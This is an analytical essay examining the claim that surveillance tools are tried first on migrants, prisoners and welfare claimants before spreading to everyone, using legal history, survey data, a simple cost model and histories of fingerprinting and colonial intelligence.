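# Are New AI Surveillance Tools Tried First on People with Little Political Voice, and What Would That Warn Us Of?

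## What is the claim, and what would count as evidence for it?

U.S. immigration officers have a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that photographs a stranger's face and searches government records for a match. According to NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026), Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told a congressional hearing in June 2026 that his department had also used facial recognition on protesters. A document that came to light the same month describes a similar app for local police.

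Many people who write about surveillance hold that governments and companies first try powerful monitoring tools on migrants, refugees, prisoners, welfare claimants and occupied or minority populations, and that the tools later reach everyone else. These groups have a weak political voice, meaning they have little power to stop or punish a government's decision, because they lack a vote, legal rights, money or public sympathy. If they are right, people could look at refugee camps and prisons to see which tools the general public will face later.

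The idea contains two claims that need separate evidence. The first-use claim is that governments and companies use new monitoring tools first on people with weak political voice. The spread claim is that they later use those tools on the wider population. If ninety out of a hundred new tools started with refugees or prisoners, but only three of those ninety later reached the general public, the first-use claim would be right and the spread claim would be wrong. If only ten started there, but nine of those ten later reached the general public, the reverse would be true.

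But suppose that, of the ninety tools that started somewhere else, eighty-one also reach the general public. Then nine in ten tools spread wherever they begin, and first use on refugees doesn't help predict whether a tool will spread. A list of tools that went from refugees to citizens, however long, can't show whether starting with refugees makes a tool more likely to spread. We would also need to know how often tools spread when they began with other groups, such as tourists or bank customers.

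### Three statements of the idea

Virginia Eubanks, then teaching at the University at Albany, wrote the first well-known version of this claim in a 2014 essay for The American Prospect, seven months after Edward Snowden began leaking documents about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). The leaks had not surprised Eubanks. About ten years earlier, a young mother on welfare, whom she calls Dorothy, had told her that a caseworker routinely read the purchase records from Dorothy's benefit card. Dorothy warned her, "You're next," and said she should pay attention.

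Eubanks calls the places where new surveillance tools are tried first "low rights environments", and says people there have "low expectations of political accountability and transparency". Her list includes poor communities and repressive social programmes, but also dictatorships and military and intelligence operations, so it covers much more than people without a political voice. She predicts, without qualification, that systems tested in such places will "eventually be used on everyone".

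The evidence is one conversation, a handful of examples and some quotations from experts. The conversation is decent evidence that a caseworker watched a welfare claimant closely in the early 2000s. It is not evidence that this kind of monitoring spread, because the NSA's programmes did not grow out of benefit cards. A different agency collected the middle class's phone records, using different tools. The clearest transfer in the American Prospect essay is a device that sends painful sound over long distances. A San Diego contractor developed it after the bombing of an American warship in Yemen in 2000, and it was used to disperse protesters in Pittsburgh in 2009. This example has dates and a destination, which most of the others lack, but the device is not a surveillance tool.

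*First They Came for the Poor* (Maréchal, 2015), a peer-reviewed history of American welfare surveillance, repeats Dorothy's warning but adds no new case to support it. It does note that welfare claimants must document their daily lives to get benefits, while tax rebates, which cost much more and mostly go to richer people, require very little paperwork. The Century Foundation, an American think tank, likewise finds that surveillance affects everyone but burdens already disadvantaged groups most. Both findings are about who is watched most, which writers on the subject easily confuse with who is watched first.

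Cory Doctorow, a science fiction writer, calls this pattern the "shitty technology adoption curve". In *Bossware and the shitty tech adoption curve*, a February 2021 post on his blog Pluralistic, he lists the groups such technology reaches in order. Asylum seekers, prisoners and parolees come first, then children, benefit claimants and mental patients, then blue-collar workers, then office workers, and finally everybody, including first-class passengers under seat-back cameras. His example is "bossware", software that lets employers log keystrokes, read email and photograph staff at their desks. Laundry workers and long-haul truckers had fought electronic monitoring before the pandemic. When offices closed, managers bought such software for people working at home, and one vendor, Interguard, reported revenue growth of 300 per cent.

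This is plausible as a sequence from low-paid to better-paid workers, but it starts partway through the claimed order, leaving out asylum seekers and prisoners, and a location device in a lorry is a different product from a keystroke logger. The order also changes between versions of the claim, which makes it hard to prove wrong. *The future of Amazon coders is the present of Amazon warehouse workers*, a Pluralistic post from March 2025, moves mental patients down to the lowest position and schoolchildren up to the same level as blue-collar workers. The same post predicts that Amazon will one day monitor its programmers as it monitors its warehouse staff, but acknowledges that the programmers still enjoy high wages and lavish perks.

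Doctorow's neatest illustration, in Pluralistic's *The Shitty Tech Adoption Curve Has a Business Model*, is that a person who ate dinner under a camera twenty years ago was probably in a maximum-security prison, while a person who does so today has probably bought a home security system. But the homeowner chose the camera, and twenty years ago shops and banks had long been filming their customers.

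Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist, did the most fieldwork of the three. *Technological Testing Grounds* (Molnar, 2020) draws on interviews with more than 40 refugees, asylum seekers and other migrants in Brussels and Greece, and on 35 meetings with officials, companies, campaigners and academics. An Ethiopian man she calls Negasi said Belgian police found him sleeping in a park and forced him to give his fingerprints. EURODAC, the European Union's database of asylum seekers' fingerprints, matched him to an earlier claim in Germany, and Belgium deported him there.

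Many of the people Molnar met in Brussels did not know exactly which technologies they had encountered on their journeys. Their accounts are strong evidence of what it is like to live under these systems, but they are weaker on whether the systems were used on refugees first. Her later book uses similar methods (legal study and ethnography) to cover more countries, according to the journal article *Review of Molnar, Petra. 2024. The Walls Have Eyes*.

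The 2020 report contains little about how surveillance tools spread. Molnar argues that they spread beyond the border in a 2024 Texas Observer interview, *'Tech Doesn't Just Stay at the Border'*. Her main example is the robot dog. The Department of Homeland Security announced robot dogs for the Mexican border in 2022, and New York's police unveiled theirs a year later. But the full order of events doesn't fit her argument, because New York's police had leased a robot dog before the border announcement and gave it up in April 2021 after a public outcry.

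Derya Ozkul, a sociologist at the University of Warwick who studied algorithms in European asylum systems, separates the two claims more clearly. In a *Q&A* with Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, she reports experiments on migrants as a finding, but offers only a forecast about citizens, saying the same technologies "can be applied" to them soon, in courts or doctors' appointments.

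### How the tools work

Most of the tools in these arguments turn information about a person's body or life into numbers and then compare the numbers. Face recognition software, for example, converts a photograph into a template, a list of numbers that describes the face, and scores how similar two templates are. It reports a match if the score passes a set threshold.

Face verification checks whether a face matches one claimed identity, as when an airport gate compares a traveller with their passport photograph. Face identification compares a face with a whole database to find out who the person is. It needs no claimed identity and can work on a picture of a crowd.

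The difference greatly affects how many mistakes occur. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. The passport gate makes one comparison, so an impostor has a one-in-a-million chance of getting through. A search of *N* records makes *N* comparisons, so it produces *N* divided by a million wrong matches on average. The app for American local police searches more than 250 million records, according to 404 Media's *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, so at that error rate one search would turn up about 250 strangers.

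Engineers can set a stricter threshold, which misses more true matches, or show only the closest candidate. If the person in the street is not in the database, the closest candidate is always somebody else. Officials tend to use "verify" for both operations. WIRED found, in reporting excerpted in beSpacific's *ICE and CBP's Face-Recognition App Can't Actually Verify Who People Are*, that Mobile Fortify does not verify the identities of the people agents stop.

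An iris scan works like face recognition but reads the pattern in the coloured ring around the pupil. Molnar writes that refugees in some aid programmes must submit to an iris scan before they can eat. A voiceprint is a numerical template of a voice that software uses to recognise the speaker. Securus Technologies, an American prison phone company, has extracted voiceprints from prisoners. German asylum officials use voice software to guess where an applicant comes from based on dialect, not to tell one speaker from another.

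Location tags, such as ankle bracelets, report where the wearer is. A phone can reveal much more, because extraction tools copy its contacts, call records and messages as well as its stored locations. Molnar lists six European countries whose laws let officials seize asylum or migration applicants' phones to extract this data.

A risk score is a numerical estimate of how likely someone is to do something officials want to prevent, usually based on records of how earlier cases turned out. Officials use the score when deciding whom to question or detain. iBorderCtrl, a European pilot project at borders in Hungary, Latvia and Greece, combined risk scores with software that was supposed to detect lying from a traveller's face and refer doubtful cases to a human officer.

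The newest of the tools is the large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns from text and can read, summarise and sort speech transcripts and messages in large numbers. Recording calls has long been cheap, but somebody had to listen to them, which limited how many people a government could follow closely. Now speech recognition can turn the recordings into text, and an LLM can read all of it and flag the few conversations that match an instruction written in plain English. Asylum offices have begun with milder uses. Ozkul describes automatic transcription in Italy and a British plan for AI summaries of asylum interviews. These tools help a caseworker in an interview that the applicant knows about, but a government would need much the same software to screen private calls.

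### A test for each case

None of the three authors set out to test the first-use claim, and the way they found their cases could not have tested it. A researcher who spends a year with refugees will come back with a list of tools that officials use on refugees, but a year with business travellers would also produce a list of tools used on them. To test the claim, a researcher has to start with a tool and trace it back to the first people it was used on, whoever they were.

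Gaps in the record could mislead in either direction. Lawyers and journalists often learn about border technology only after officials have deployed it, as Molnar told the Texas Observer, so some early uses on migrants may be missing from the public record. But people with little political voice are not always watched more. *The Surveillance Gap*, a law review article, describes low-wage workers, many of them undocumented immigrants, whose jobs leave no ordinary paper trail and who barely appear in official records.

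Five questions, put to every case in the same way, guard against the worst of this:

1. On whom did anyone first use the tool, and when? First use means the earliest documented use on real people outside a laboratory, and pilots count.
2. Did anyone else come under the same tool earlier?
3. Whom did the tool's users watch next?
4. By what route did the tool get there?
5. How many years did it take?

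People skip the second question most often, and its answer can overturn a case. The face-scanning app for local police draws on a matching service that, as NPR notes, already checked passengers on international flights. Those passengers include many people with votes, lawyers and money. Whether the case supports the first-use claim therefore depends on whether "the tool" means the app or the matching service, and an honest account has to use the same definition throughout.

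The route matters because two agencies can buy similar products without learning from each other. Spread, in the strict sense, is the later use of the same tool, its data or its direct successor on people outside the group first watched. One common route is function creep, the use of a system or its data for purposes other than the one first announced. The count of years is needed because of the word "eventually", since a prediction without a deadline can't be proved wrong. A tool that has stayed in refugee camps for fifteen years is evidence against the spread claim, but if it arrived only two years ago, it is too soon to count it either way.

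"Whom next?" also has several possible answers, and they prove very different things. A tool may spread to a similar group. Molnar reports that Securus has moved from prisons into immigration detention, and the people detained there have no more political voice than prisoners. A tool may also catch citizens who are in contact with the group first watched, such as relatives, neighbours and volunteers. Monitoring a prisoner's phone calls, for example, also monitors the people on the other end. A government may use the tool against political opponents, including protesters, journalists and opposition politicians. They are few, but a government that wants to escape its critics has most to gain from watching them, so this kind of spread matters more than their number suggests. Or the tool may reach everyone, as Eubanks and Doctorow predict. A tool that spreads only as far as protesters would not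 fulfil that prediction, even if it did a great deal of harm.

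## Why would a tool start with people who have little say, and how would it then spread?

The dates in a case history can show that a tool was first used on refugees, but not why, and predicting the next case depends on the reason. If officials choose refugees because refugees can't object, the next tool will probably start with refugees too, whatever it does. If officials choose borders because that is where they most need to identify strangers, only tools for identifying strangers are likely to start there.

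### Weaker legal protection

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution usually requires officials to have a warrant, or at least some grounds for suspicion, before they search someone. The border is an exception. In United States v. Ramsey (1977), the Supreme Court upheld a search in which customs officers opened letters from Thailand and found heroin. It held that a search at the border is reasonable because of where it happens. In 2014, the Court required police to get a warrant before searching an arrested person's phone. Lower courts have disagreed about how much of that protection a traveller has at the border.

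The border rule applies to American citizens too. A surgeon coming home from holiday has no more right to refuse a suitcase search than an asylum seeker has. But officers can't keep the surgeon out of the country, and the surgeon can probably afford a lawyer. Legal protection is weak for everyone at the border, and the groups differ mainly in what they can do about a search afterwards.

Prisoners have even less protection. Russell Palmer, a prisoner in Virginia, complained that an officer had searched his cell only to harass him and had destroyed his belongings. In Hudson v. Palmer (1984), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the Fourth Amendment doesn't limit cell searches, because prisoners have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their cells. The Court reasoned that guards can't keep a prison safe without watching closely. Although the case concerned a physical search, the ruling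 gives a prison much of the legal argument it would need to try out face-recognising cameras.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, treats migration and policing differently from most other fields. It bans a few uses of AI and labels others "high-risk", allowing them on conditions such as human oversight and registration in an EU database.

The EU's AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in "publicly accessible spaces", except for purposes such as finding abduction victims or suspects in serious crimes, according to the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. An explanatory passage of the Act, available on artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes prisons and border control from those spaces. The European Commission gives live facial recognition at border crossings as an example of high-risk AI, so border guards may use it under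 certain conditions, while police in a town square usually may not.

The Act also bans software that infers people's emotions at work or in school, with exceptions for medicine and safety. At the border, it only classes lie detectors as high-risk. One of the Commission's examples is a system that analyses how a traveller speaks and behaves in an interview and gives the officer a "credibility indicator". The EU's own data protection bodies had urged lawmakers to ban border lie detectors, as the legal scholar Evelien Brouwer recounts in *EU’s AI Act and Migration Control. Shortcomings in Safeguarding Fundamental Rights* (Verfassungsblog, 2024).

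Some of the conditions can also be looser for police and migration officials. Normally, two trained people must separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. *Article 14* in the European Commission's edition of the Act waives this rule in policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The European Commission's *Article 49* puts police and migration systems in a non-public section of the database, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. This makes it harder for people to find out about these systems and object to them.

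Some tools may fall outside the high-risk rules. Going by the Commission's examples, software that scans an asylum seeker's phone and lists everywhere the phone has been could count as a "preparatory task", provided the software doesn't favour one piece of information over another.

As of December 2026, the high-risk conditions do not yet apply to anyone. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as migration control, because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make older systems comply. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, AI components that enter service in the EU's large shared databases, including EURODAC, before 2 August 2027 need not comply until 31 December 2030.

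Most of the delay has nothing to do with migrants. The December 2027 date also covers AI that employers use to choose staff. The shared databases get only five months more than other public systems, and a private company's older system can stay outside the rules until its design changes significantly. The lie detectors, the hidden register and the waiver of the two-person check are better evidence than these dates that migrants get special treatment. But the register and the waiver also cover policing, so citizens whom the police suspect lose the same protection.

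### Low political cost, captive people and money

A minister who approves face identification for commuters may lose votes over it. Asylum seekers can't vote, and neither can prisoners in most American states. Watching them is less politically risky, though campaigners, journalists and judges can still object on their behalf. Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, sued for documents about iBorderCtrl, the lie-detection pilot. Brouwer notes that the EU's highest court accepted limits on what officials had to disclose because of the commercial interests of the organisations involved.

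Captive people are also useful to a developer. When refusing an iris scan can mean going without food, almost nobody refuses, and consent means very little. In a trial with volunteers, the people who worry most about privacy stay away, and others drop out. In a camp or prison, the developer gets data on nearly everyone, often repeatedly, and the staff may already know who each person is, which makes it easier to count the software's mistakes.

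Emergencies bring agencies money that they must spend by a deadline. David Karpa, who studies public support for surveillance, writes in *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening* that in 2025 Congress gave US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) $75 billion to spend by September 2029, with no reporting requirements. Most of that money is for detention and staff, but an agency with a large budget and a spending deadline has less reason to wait for others to test a product first.

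Starting with people who have little say suits the sellers. A company with a new product has trouble finding its first customer, because buyers ask who else uses it and how well it works. Border agencies can provide both a reference and performance data. Public research money can provide the same things before the product has any customers, as it did for iBorderCtrl.

### A simple model

All of these causes fit into one inequality. An agency tries a tool on a group when

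*B* > *p* × *C*

where *B* is the benefit the agency expects, *p* is the chance that an objection succeeds, and *C* is what a successful objection would cost the agency in damages, cancelled contracts and lost support.

Suppose using a tool on either asylum seekers or commuters would bring an agency $4 million in benefits, and a successful objection would cost it $20 million. The groups differ only in political voice, so objections succeed 5 per cent of the time for asylum seekers and 50 per cent of the time for commuters. The expected cost is then $1 million for asylum seekers and $10 million for commuters. The benefit exceeds the expected cost only for asylum seekers, so the agency tries the tool on them and not on commuters.

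By the same arithmetic, political voice determines which group the agency starts with only if the tool is worth between $1 million and $10 million. If it were worth $15 million, the agency would gain by using it on either group and would have no reason to start with asylum seekers. If it were worth $500,000, the agency wouldn't use it on either group. We should therefore expect tools of doubtful value to be used disproportionately on groups with little political voice, while an obviously useful tool could start with anyone.

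The model also gives two ways for the tool to spread from asylum seekers to commuters. The trial might improve the software so much that using it on commuters becomes worth $11 million, more than the $10 million expected cost. Or the agency might win a court case that cuts the commuters' chance of a successful objection from 50 to 15 per cent. The expected cost of using it on them would then fall to $3 million, less than the original $4 million benefit. If neither the benefit nor the chance of a successful objection changes, the agency keeps using the tool only on asylum seekers.

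Officials don't work this out explicitly, and several offices with different interests usually share the decision. The model still shows what would have to be true for political weakness to matter.

### Perhaps borders and prisons simply need these tools more

The main rival explanation is that officials try new tools first at borders and in prisons because their work there is to identify and watch people. Many asylum seekers arrive without a passport, sometimes because they had to flee without one, and officials have to find out who they are. Prison guards have to prevent escapes, assaults and suicides. An office block has few such problems. On this view, agencies would still start with borders and prisons if everyone there had a vote and a good lawyer.

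This explanation fits the same inequality. Suppose now that border travellers and commuters have equal political voice, but identifying travellers is worth twice as much to the agency.

| Invented case | Benefit | Chance objection succeeds | Expected cost | Does the agency try it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice differs: asylum seekers | $4m | 5% | $1m | Yes |
| Voice differs: commuters | $4m | 50% | $10m | No |
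| Need differs: border travellers | $8m | 25% | $5m | Yes |
| Need differs: commuters | $4m | 25% | $5m | No |

A tool might start at the border because the need is greatest there or because the people there have little say. An outsider who knows only where it started can't tell which, and more border cases wouldn't help. Useful evidence comes from places where the need is great but people have more say, or where the need is small but people have little say.

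At an airport, officials have to establish the identity of both business travellers and asylum seekers. If new identification tools usually begin at the ordinary passport queue, the need to identify people is the better explanation for where they start. If they usually begin in the asylum interview room, a better explanation is that asylum seekers have little political voice.

Rich people who evade tax are another good test of whether the state's need or people's political voice matters more. The state has a strong need to watch them, because a single case can involve more money than thousands of welfare claims, but they also have a strong political voice. If tax inspectors get new monitoring tools as early as welfare inspectors do, need matters more than voice. Maréchal's contrast between the paperwork for tax rebates and for welfare suggests that political weakness matters, but it doesn't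 show whom officials checked first.

Researchers could also look for a group whose political voice changed while the need to watch it stayed the same. For example, a court might give detained migrants a new right to sue. If the agency then stopped using its newest tools on them, or moved the tools to people without that right, it probably chose the migrants because they had little power to object. It would be simpler to compare prisons in Maine and Vermont, where prisoners can vote, with prisons in similar states, but two small states can't provide much evidence, and a few thousand prisoners' votes may not worry a governor.

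An agency's response to a failing tool is also informative. An agency with a real need should check whether the tool works and drop it if it doesn't, while one that faces no effective objection can keep a bad tool for years. Lie detection at the border looks suspicious by this standard, because experts whom Brouwer cites consider it pseudo-science. But iBorderCtrl was a research pilot, and officials who wanted to know whether the software worked would also have run one.

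Some of the need for a tool comes from people's lack of a vote. Belgian police had to match Negasi's fingerprints because European rules send many asylum seekers back to the country where they first applied. Without such rules, police would have much less to match, and governments wrote them for people who couldn't vote against them.

### What voters accept

The political risk of using a tool depends partly on what voters will accept. In *Understanding public acceptance of data collection by intelligence services in the Netherlands*, Oomens, van Wegberg and colleagues (2025) measured this by asking 1,423 Dutch people to rate short descriptions of intelligence operations. The descriptions varied in six features, including the threat, the method and the target. Each person rated six descriptions on a scale from 1 (very unacceptable) to 7 (very acceptable).

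Respondents were happiest with operations against a few residents of a country outside the EU, followed by a few residents of the Netherlands, then thousands of people outside the EU, and finally thousands of Dutch residents. So they accepted surveillance of foreigners more readily, but numbers also mattered, enough that they would rather have their intelligence service watch a few Dutch residents than thousands of foreigners. This doesn't fit well with the idea that voters will accept anything that happens to outsiders, because a tool in a refugee camp usually covers everyone there.

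The experiment did not include prisoners or asylum seekers as targets of surveillance, and the type of threat affected respondents' willingness to accept surveillance more than the target did. Acceptance was highest for preventing a terrorist attack and lowest for countering disinformation.

*Counterterrorism Policies and Attitudes Towards Out-Groups* (Christensen and Aars, 2021), a survey experiment on police wiretapping in Norway, found that people distinguished radical Muslims from Muslims in general. That looks more like a judgement about danger than indifference to a minority, so it supports the need explanation, at least for need as voters see it.

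An American poll makes the link with political weakness look even looser. YouGov (2025) asked 1,131 US citizens whose online activity the government could acceptably monitor. Sixty-five per cent accepted it for "illegal immigrants", but 66 per cent accepted it for politicians, who have more political voice than almost anyone. Yet agencies are less ready to try new tools on senators than on migrants, presumably because senators can cut an agency's budget, so public opinion is not the only thing that holds agencies back.

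People seem more relaxed about surveillance when they expect it to fall on somebody else. In 2022, Karpa and a colleague surveyed 1,000 Americans about an imaginary government system that combined face recognition, video and official records. Some read that it could identify people at unauthorised protests, and about 41 per cent of that group approved. Approval in the group was 33 per cent among people under 30 and 51 per cent among those over 60. Karpa suggests that younger people saw themselves as potential targets. Age groups differ in many other ways, so the survey can't confirm this.

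The evidence on sympathy is better. *Testing Snowden's Hypothesis* reports a national survey and two experiments on why people oppose government surveillance. Empathy with groups other than one's own increased opposition, but information about actual surveillance practices did not. The Dutch results are similar. Respondents who worried about other people's privacy gave lower ratings, while worry about their own privacy made no significant difference. If this is generally true, a newspaper investigation into a tool used on refugees will change few minds among readers who don't already care about refugees.

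### Coyne and Hall's four channels

The most detailed theory of how a tool would move from a weak group to a stronger one comes from two economists, Christopher Coyne and Abigail Hall, in *Tyranny Comes Home*. They set out to explain the boomerang effect, in which methods of control that a government developed on a foreign or colonised population are later used at home. Governments face fewer constraints abroad, so they can treat a foreign intervention as a "testing ground". One of their examples is the American occupation of the Philippines, which began in 1898. The methods then come home through four channels.

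The first channel moves money and authority from towns and regions to the capital, because national governments plan and pay for foreign interventions. Local authorities come to depend on national grants and equipment, which makes it harder to refuse what the capital offers. A town can block this channel if it pays for its own police and its council has to approve new surveillance tools in public.

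Meanwhile, the people who carry out the intervention learn skills, such as compiling files on a population or putting down resistance. They also get used to treating people this way and may come to find it normal. But some skills work only where the staff have unusual powers. An interrogator who is used to locking up anyone who won't answer, for example, has learned little that will help with a suspect who has a lawyer present.

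Then these people come home and take jobs in domestic agencies or security firms, where they recommend the methods they know. Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a watchdog group, found that 70 per cent of the 108 top-ranking generals and admirals who retired between 2009 and 2011 went to work for defence contractors or consultants. This shows that senior officers move into industry, but not that they bring surveillance methods with them. A waiting period before former officials may sell to the government would slow this spread, as would a lack of interest from agencies at home.

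Finally, equipment gets cheaper once a government has paid to develop it for use abroad, because the police at home can buy it without bearing that cost. Modern surveillance is also less visible than older forms of control. King Leopold of Belgium ruled the Congo through mutilation and murder, and he could hardly have brought those methods home without Belgians noticing. But a low price doesn't help equipment spread if it depends on a captive population. An iris scanner works at a food distribution point because everyone there has enrolled and has to stand in front of it, which isn't true of people on a shopping street.

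The theory concerns foreign interventions, but most of the groups in the first-use claim live inside the country that watches them. Staff and equipment have less distance to cover from a border post to a police station than from Manila to Washington, so the last three channels should work at least as well. The first channel fits less well because states and counties run most American prisons, and a tool can pass from one county jail to the next without involving the federal government.

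Coyne and Hall's theory is also hard to refute, because it allows that the effect may take decades and that some interventions may change little or nothing at home. A historian can therefore connect almost any police method to some earlier war. A fair test would list every method the government used abroad and then count how many were later used at home.

### Data, sales, precedent and habit

Data can spread even when equipment doesn't. If police investigating a burglary search a database of asylum seekers' fingerprints, they don't need to buy a new scanner. This is function creep, but it isn't yet spread in the strict sense, because the people in the database are still asylum seekers. A contact list copied from a migrant's phone, however, may include the names and numbers of citizens who have never been near a border.

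Reuse can also run in the opposite direction, when the government uses data gathered mostly from citizens to find migrants. According to Karpa, ICE decides where to carry out raids using addresses from the health records of 79 million Americans covered by Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Deleting data early and storing it separately would block both kinds of reuse, but only if this happens before anyone shares the data, because afterwards no official can be sure of having found every copy.

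Vendors have their own reason to spread a tool, since copying software costs almost nothing and there are far more shops, schools and employers than prisons. A prison contract gives a company income while it improves the product, and then a reference to show the next buyer. A government that pays for the development could limit this by forbidding resale in the contract. Perhaps more often, a tool doesn't spread because customers who are free to leave won't put up with a product that prisoners have to accept.

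Legal precedent can help a tool spread or keep it from spreading, depending on the court's reasons. If a court approves face identification at the border because a face is visible to everyone, police can make the same argument about a street. But the court in Hudson v. Palmer reasoned that guards must watch prisoners closely to keep order, which applies only to prisons and leaves people at home with the protection they had before. The AI Act's ban on live face identification similarly covers the street but not borders or prisons. Legal limits like these can make a tool more likely to be used first on people with little say, but less likely to spread to everyone else.

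The last route is habit. Coyne and Hall argue that citizens become more accepting of government power as foreign interventions continue. A one-off survey can't test this because it doesn't track opinion over time, but YouGov has results on a related question from two different years. In March 2017, 35 per cent of Americans said they would sacrifice some privacy for less crime and terrorism, and in 2025, 42 per cent did. The rise is small, and fear of crime could explain it as well as habit could. In the same 2025 poll, 56 per cent still called the collection of Americans' phone and internet data an unnecessary intrusion.

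People also have to know about a tool to get used to it. An agency that hides a system in a non-public register avoids objections at first, but when it later wants to use the system on voters, they may object as strongly as they would have at the start.

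## Did older surveillance techniques follow this path?

Most AI monitoring tools are too new for us to know where they will end up, but older techniques have been around long enough to trace. British officials in India began taking fingerprints in the nineteenth century. The US Army built up files and networks of informants in the Philippines around 1900. In the 1980s, American courts introduced electronic ankle monitors and welfare offices introduced payment cards. We can find out who each technique was used on first, who it was used on next, and how many years passed between the two.

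### Fingerprinting

In 1858, William Herschel, a young British official in Bengal, ordered road-building material from Rajyadhar Konai. To make it harder for Konai to deny his signature later, Herschel inked Konai's hand and pressed it onto the back of the contract. In *The Origin of Finger-Printing* (1916), Herschel admitted that he had only wanted to frighten Konai. It took him years of comparing old and new prints to become sure that the patterns don't change.

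For nearly twenty years, fingerprinting was mostly a hobby for Herschel. He took prints from a doctor, two judges, the head of the Bengal police and the Maharajah of Nuddea. He began the first official trial in 1877, while running the district of Hooghly, near Calcutta. He took prints from government pensioners, people registering deeds and criminals he was sending to prison. He started with the pensioners because there were few of them and the registry clerks still needed training.

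So fingerprinting covered both criminals and innocent people within months, rather than starting with criminals and spreading later. Some of the people registering deeds presumably owned property, but all of them lived under a colonial government they couldn't vote out. This supports the claim that new surveillance tools are used first on people with little political voice.

Herschel seems to have adopted fingerprinting more because he needed to prevent fraud than because he was looking for people who couldn't object. Landlords and tenants brought forged leases to court, and convicts sometimes hired substitutes to serve their sentences. He suspected that one prisoner had escaped by buying a corpse and faking his own death.

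Experiments under colonial rule still carried political risk. Around 1862, Herschel asked the Bengal government to require fingerprints on rent documents. It did nothing, because violent disputes over indigo farming were just calming down and officials didn't want a new controversy. In 1877 he worried that Hindus might see the ink as a threat to their caste, and he remembered the rebellion of 1857, so he employed Hindus to take the prints, using ink that one of them had made. People without a vote could still revolt, so an objection was unlikely but could have severe consequences.

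Herschel asked the Inspector of Jails to let him try the method in other prisons, got a discouraging reply and left India in 1878. Edward Henry, the head of the Bengal police, revived the idea in the 1890s. He and his assistants Azizul Haque and Chandra Bose worked out how to sort prints by pattern, so that a clerk could find a matching card without searching the whole collection. The Bengal police identified 345 criminals this way in 1898 and 569 in 1899, according to Down To Earth's *Sense of self*.

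Courts were more cautious. *Finger Prints and Finger Printing*, a history of the technique, describes the 1898 case of Charan, who had left two brown smudges on a calendar at the scene of a murder. The court convicted him of theft but acquitted him of murder because nobody had seen the killing.

Henry then moved to London as an assistant commissioner of the Metropolitan Police and opened its fingerprint bureau on 1 July 1901. Times Higher Education's *A handy detection method at tips of imperial fingers* calls Bengal the system's "colonial laboratory". The label fits Henry's filing method, because he brought it back to Britain within a few years and used it on people the police had arrested.

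Britain might have started fingerprinting without him, though. A government committee had approved the idea in 1894, and by 1895 the London police were adding fingerprints to their records of prisoners. Some of the evidence did come from Bengal, because Herschel had given old prints to the scientist Francis Galton, who used them to show that the patterns last. But Henry Faulds, a Scottish doctor working in Japan, had proposed fingerprinting in 1880. Deseret News' *London fingerprint bureau turns 100* points out that the world's first fingerprint bureau opened outside the British Empire, in Argentina, in 1892.

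Civilian uses followed quickly in some places. In 1902, New York's Civil Service Commission began fingerprinting job applicants to stop them from sending someone else to sit their exams. New York's state prisons started a year later. Here people with a vote and good prospects were fingerprinted before prisoners, apparently because of the impersonation problem.

Governments took much longer to fingerprint whole populations. European Union countries had to include fingerprints in new passports from 2009, and in 2010 India began enrolling residents in Aadhaar, an identity system that now covers more than a billion people.

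### Body measurement started in Paris

Before fingerprinting, many police forces identified people by their body measurements. Alphonse Bertillon of the Paris police started this system in the early 1880s, measuring the heads, feet and fingers of people under arrest. The police filed the measurements in order so that they could recognise a repeat offender who gave a false name.

London police also had trouble identifying people with earlier convictions. Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates, reports that an MP asked about Bertillon's system of body measurements in August 1887. A detective had sworn in court that a prisoner was a man with an earlier conviction, then admitted his mistake when the man who had that conviction appeared in court. The London police later adopted Bertillon's system, and the Bengal police used it until fingerprints replaced it.

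The method went from Europe to the colonies, which is a problem for the boomerang effect. It is much less of a problem for the first-use claim, because people under arrest in Paris were in a poor position to refuse, even though many of the men among them could vote. A government doesn't need a colony to find people who have little say. *Information Technology, Surveillance, and Race in the US* (Jefferson, 2022) describes the identity papers that controlled the movements of enslaved people outside plantations, and the identity cards that American officials used to enforce the ban on Chinese immigration after 1882.

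### Files and informants in the Philippines

The best-known argument that surveillance methods came home from a colony is about the American occupation of the Philippines. In *Policing America's Empire*, Alfred McCoy (2009) argues that the occupiers slowly crushed a nationalist revolution with a mixture of force, surveillance and incriminating information. The methods then reached the United States during the First World War, "through both personnel and policies". In *Enforcing Empire Through a Global Surveillance State*, McCoy, like Coyne and Hall, stresses how few restraints officials faced abroad.

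The key figure was Ralph Van Deman, an army officer who had set up an intelligence organisation in Manila. On 3 May 1917, less than a month after the United States entered the war, he took charge of a new military intelligence section in Washington. By 1918 it had more than 1,400 staff, according to *Ralph Van Deman becomes father of modern American military intelligence* (Tagg, 2017).

*The Middle Years*, part of a history of American intelligence published by the Senate's Church Committee, describes how Van Deman's agents went undercover among members of the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical trade union, and among immigrants from enemy countries in New York, Philadelphia and Chicago. These people had little political voice either. But Van Deman also used volunteers who informed on their neighbours, and after retiring in 1929 he built up huge private files on activists, from liberals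 to communists. Between 1952 and 1962, three governors of California used what remained of these files to check candidates for state jobs, so by then the files were being used on people close to power.

This is a weaker example of the spread claim than it looks, because very little of the organisation in Manila came back to the United States. When the United States entered the war in 1917, 19 years after the occupation began in 1898, the Army's intelligence staff consisted of two officers and two clerks. Van Deman asked the Chief of Staff three times for a proper unit and was refused each time. According to Tagg, the Chief of Staff thought it would duplicate British and French work. Van Deman got his unit after he persuaded a novelist and Washington's chief of police to lobby the Secretary of War. The U.S. Army's *MI History* notes that in France the Army organised its headquarters intelligence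 on the British model.

In his 2011 review of *Policing America's Empire*, Paul Kramer accepts that Van Deman carried methods of processing intelligence from Manila to Washington. McCoy also traces the American Protective League, an association of amateur detectives who spied on other Americans during the war, to techniques from the colony. Kramer doubts that the evidence supports this link.

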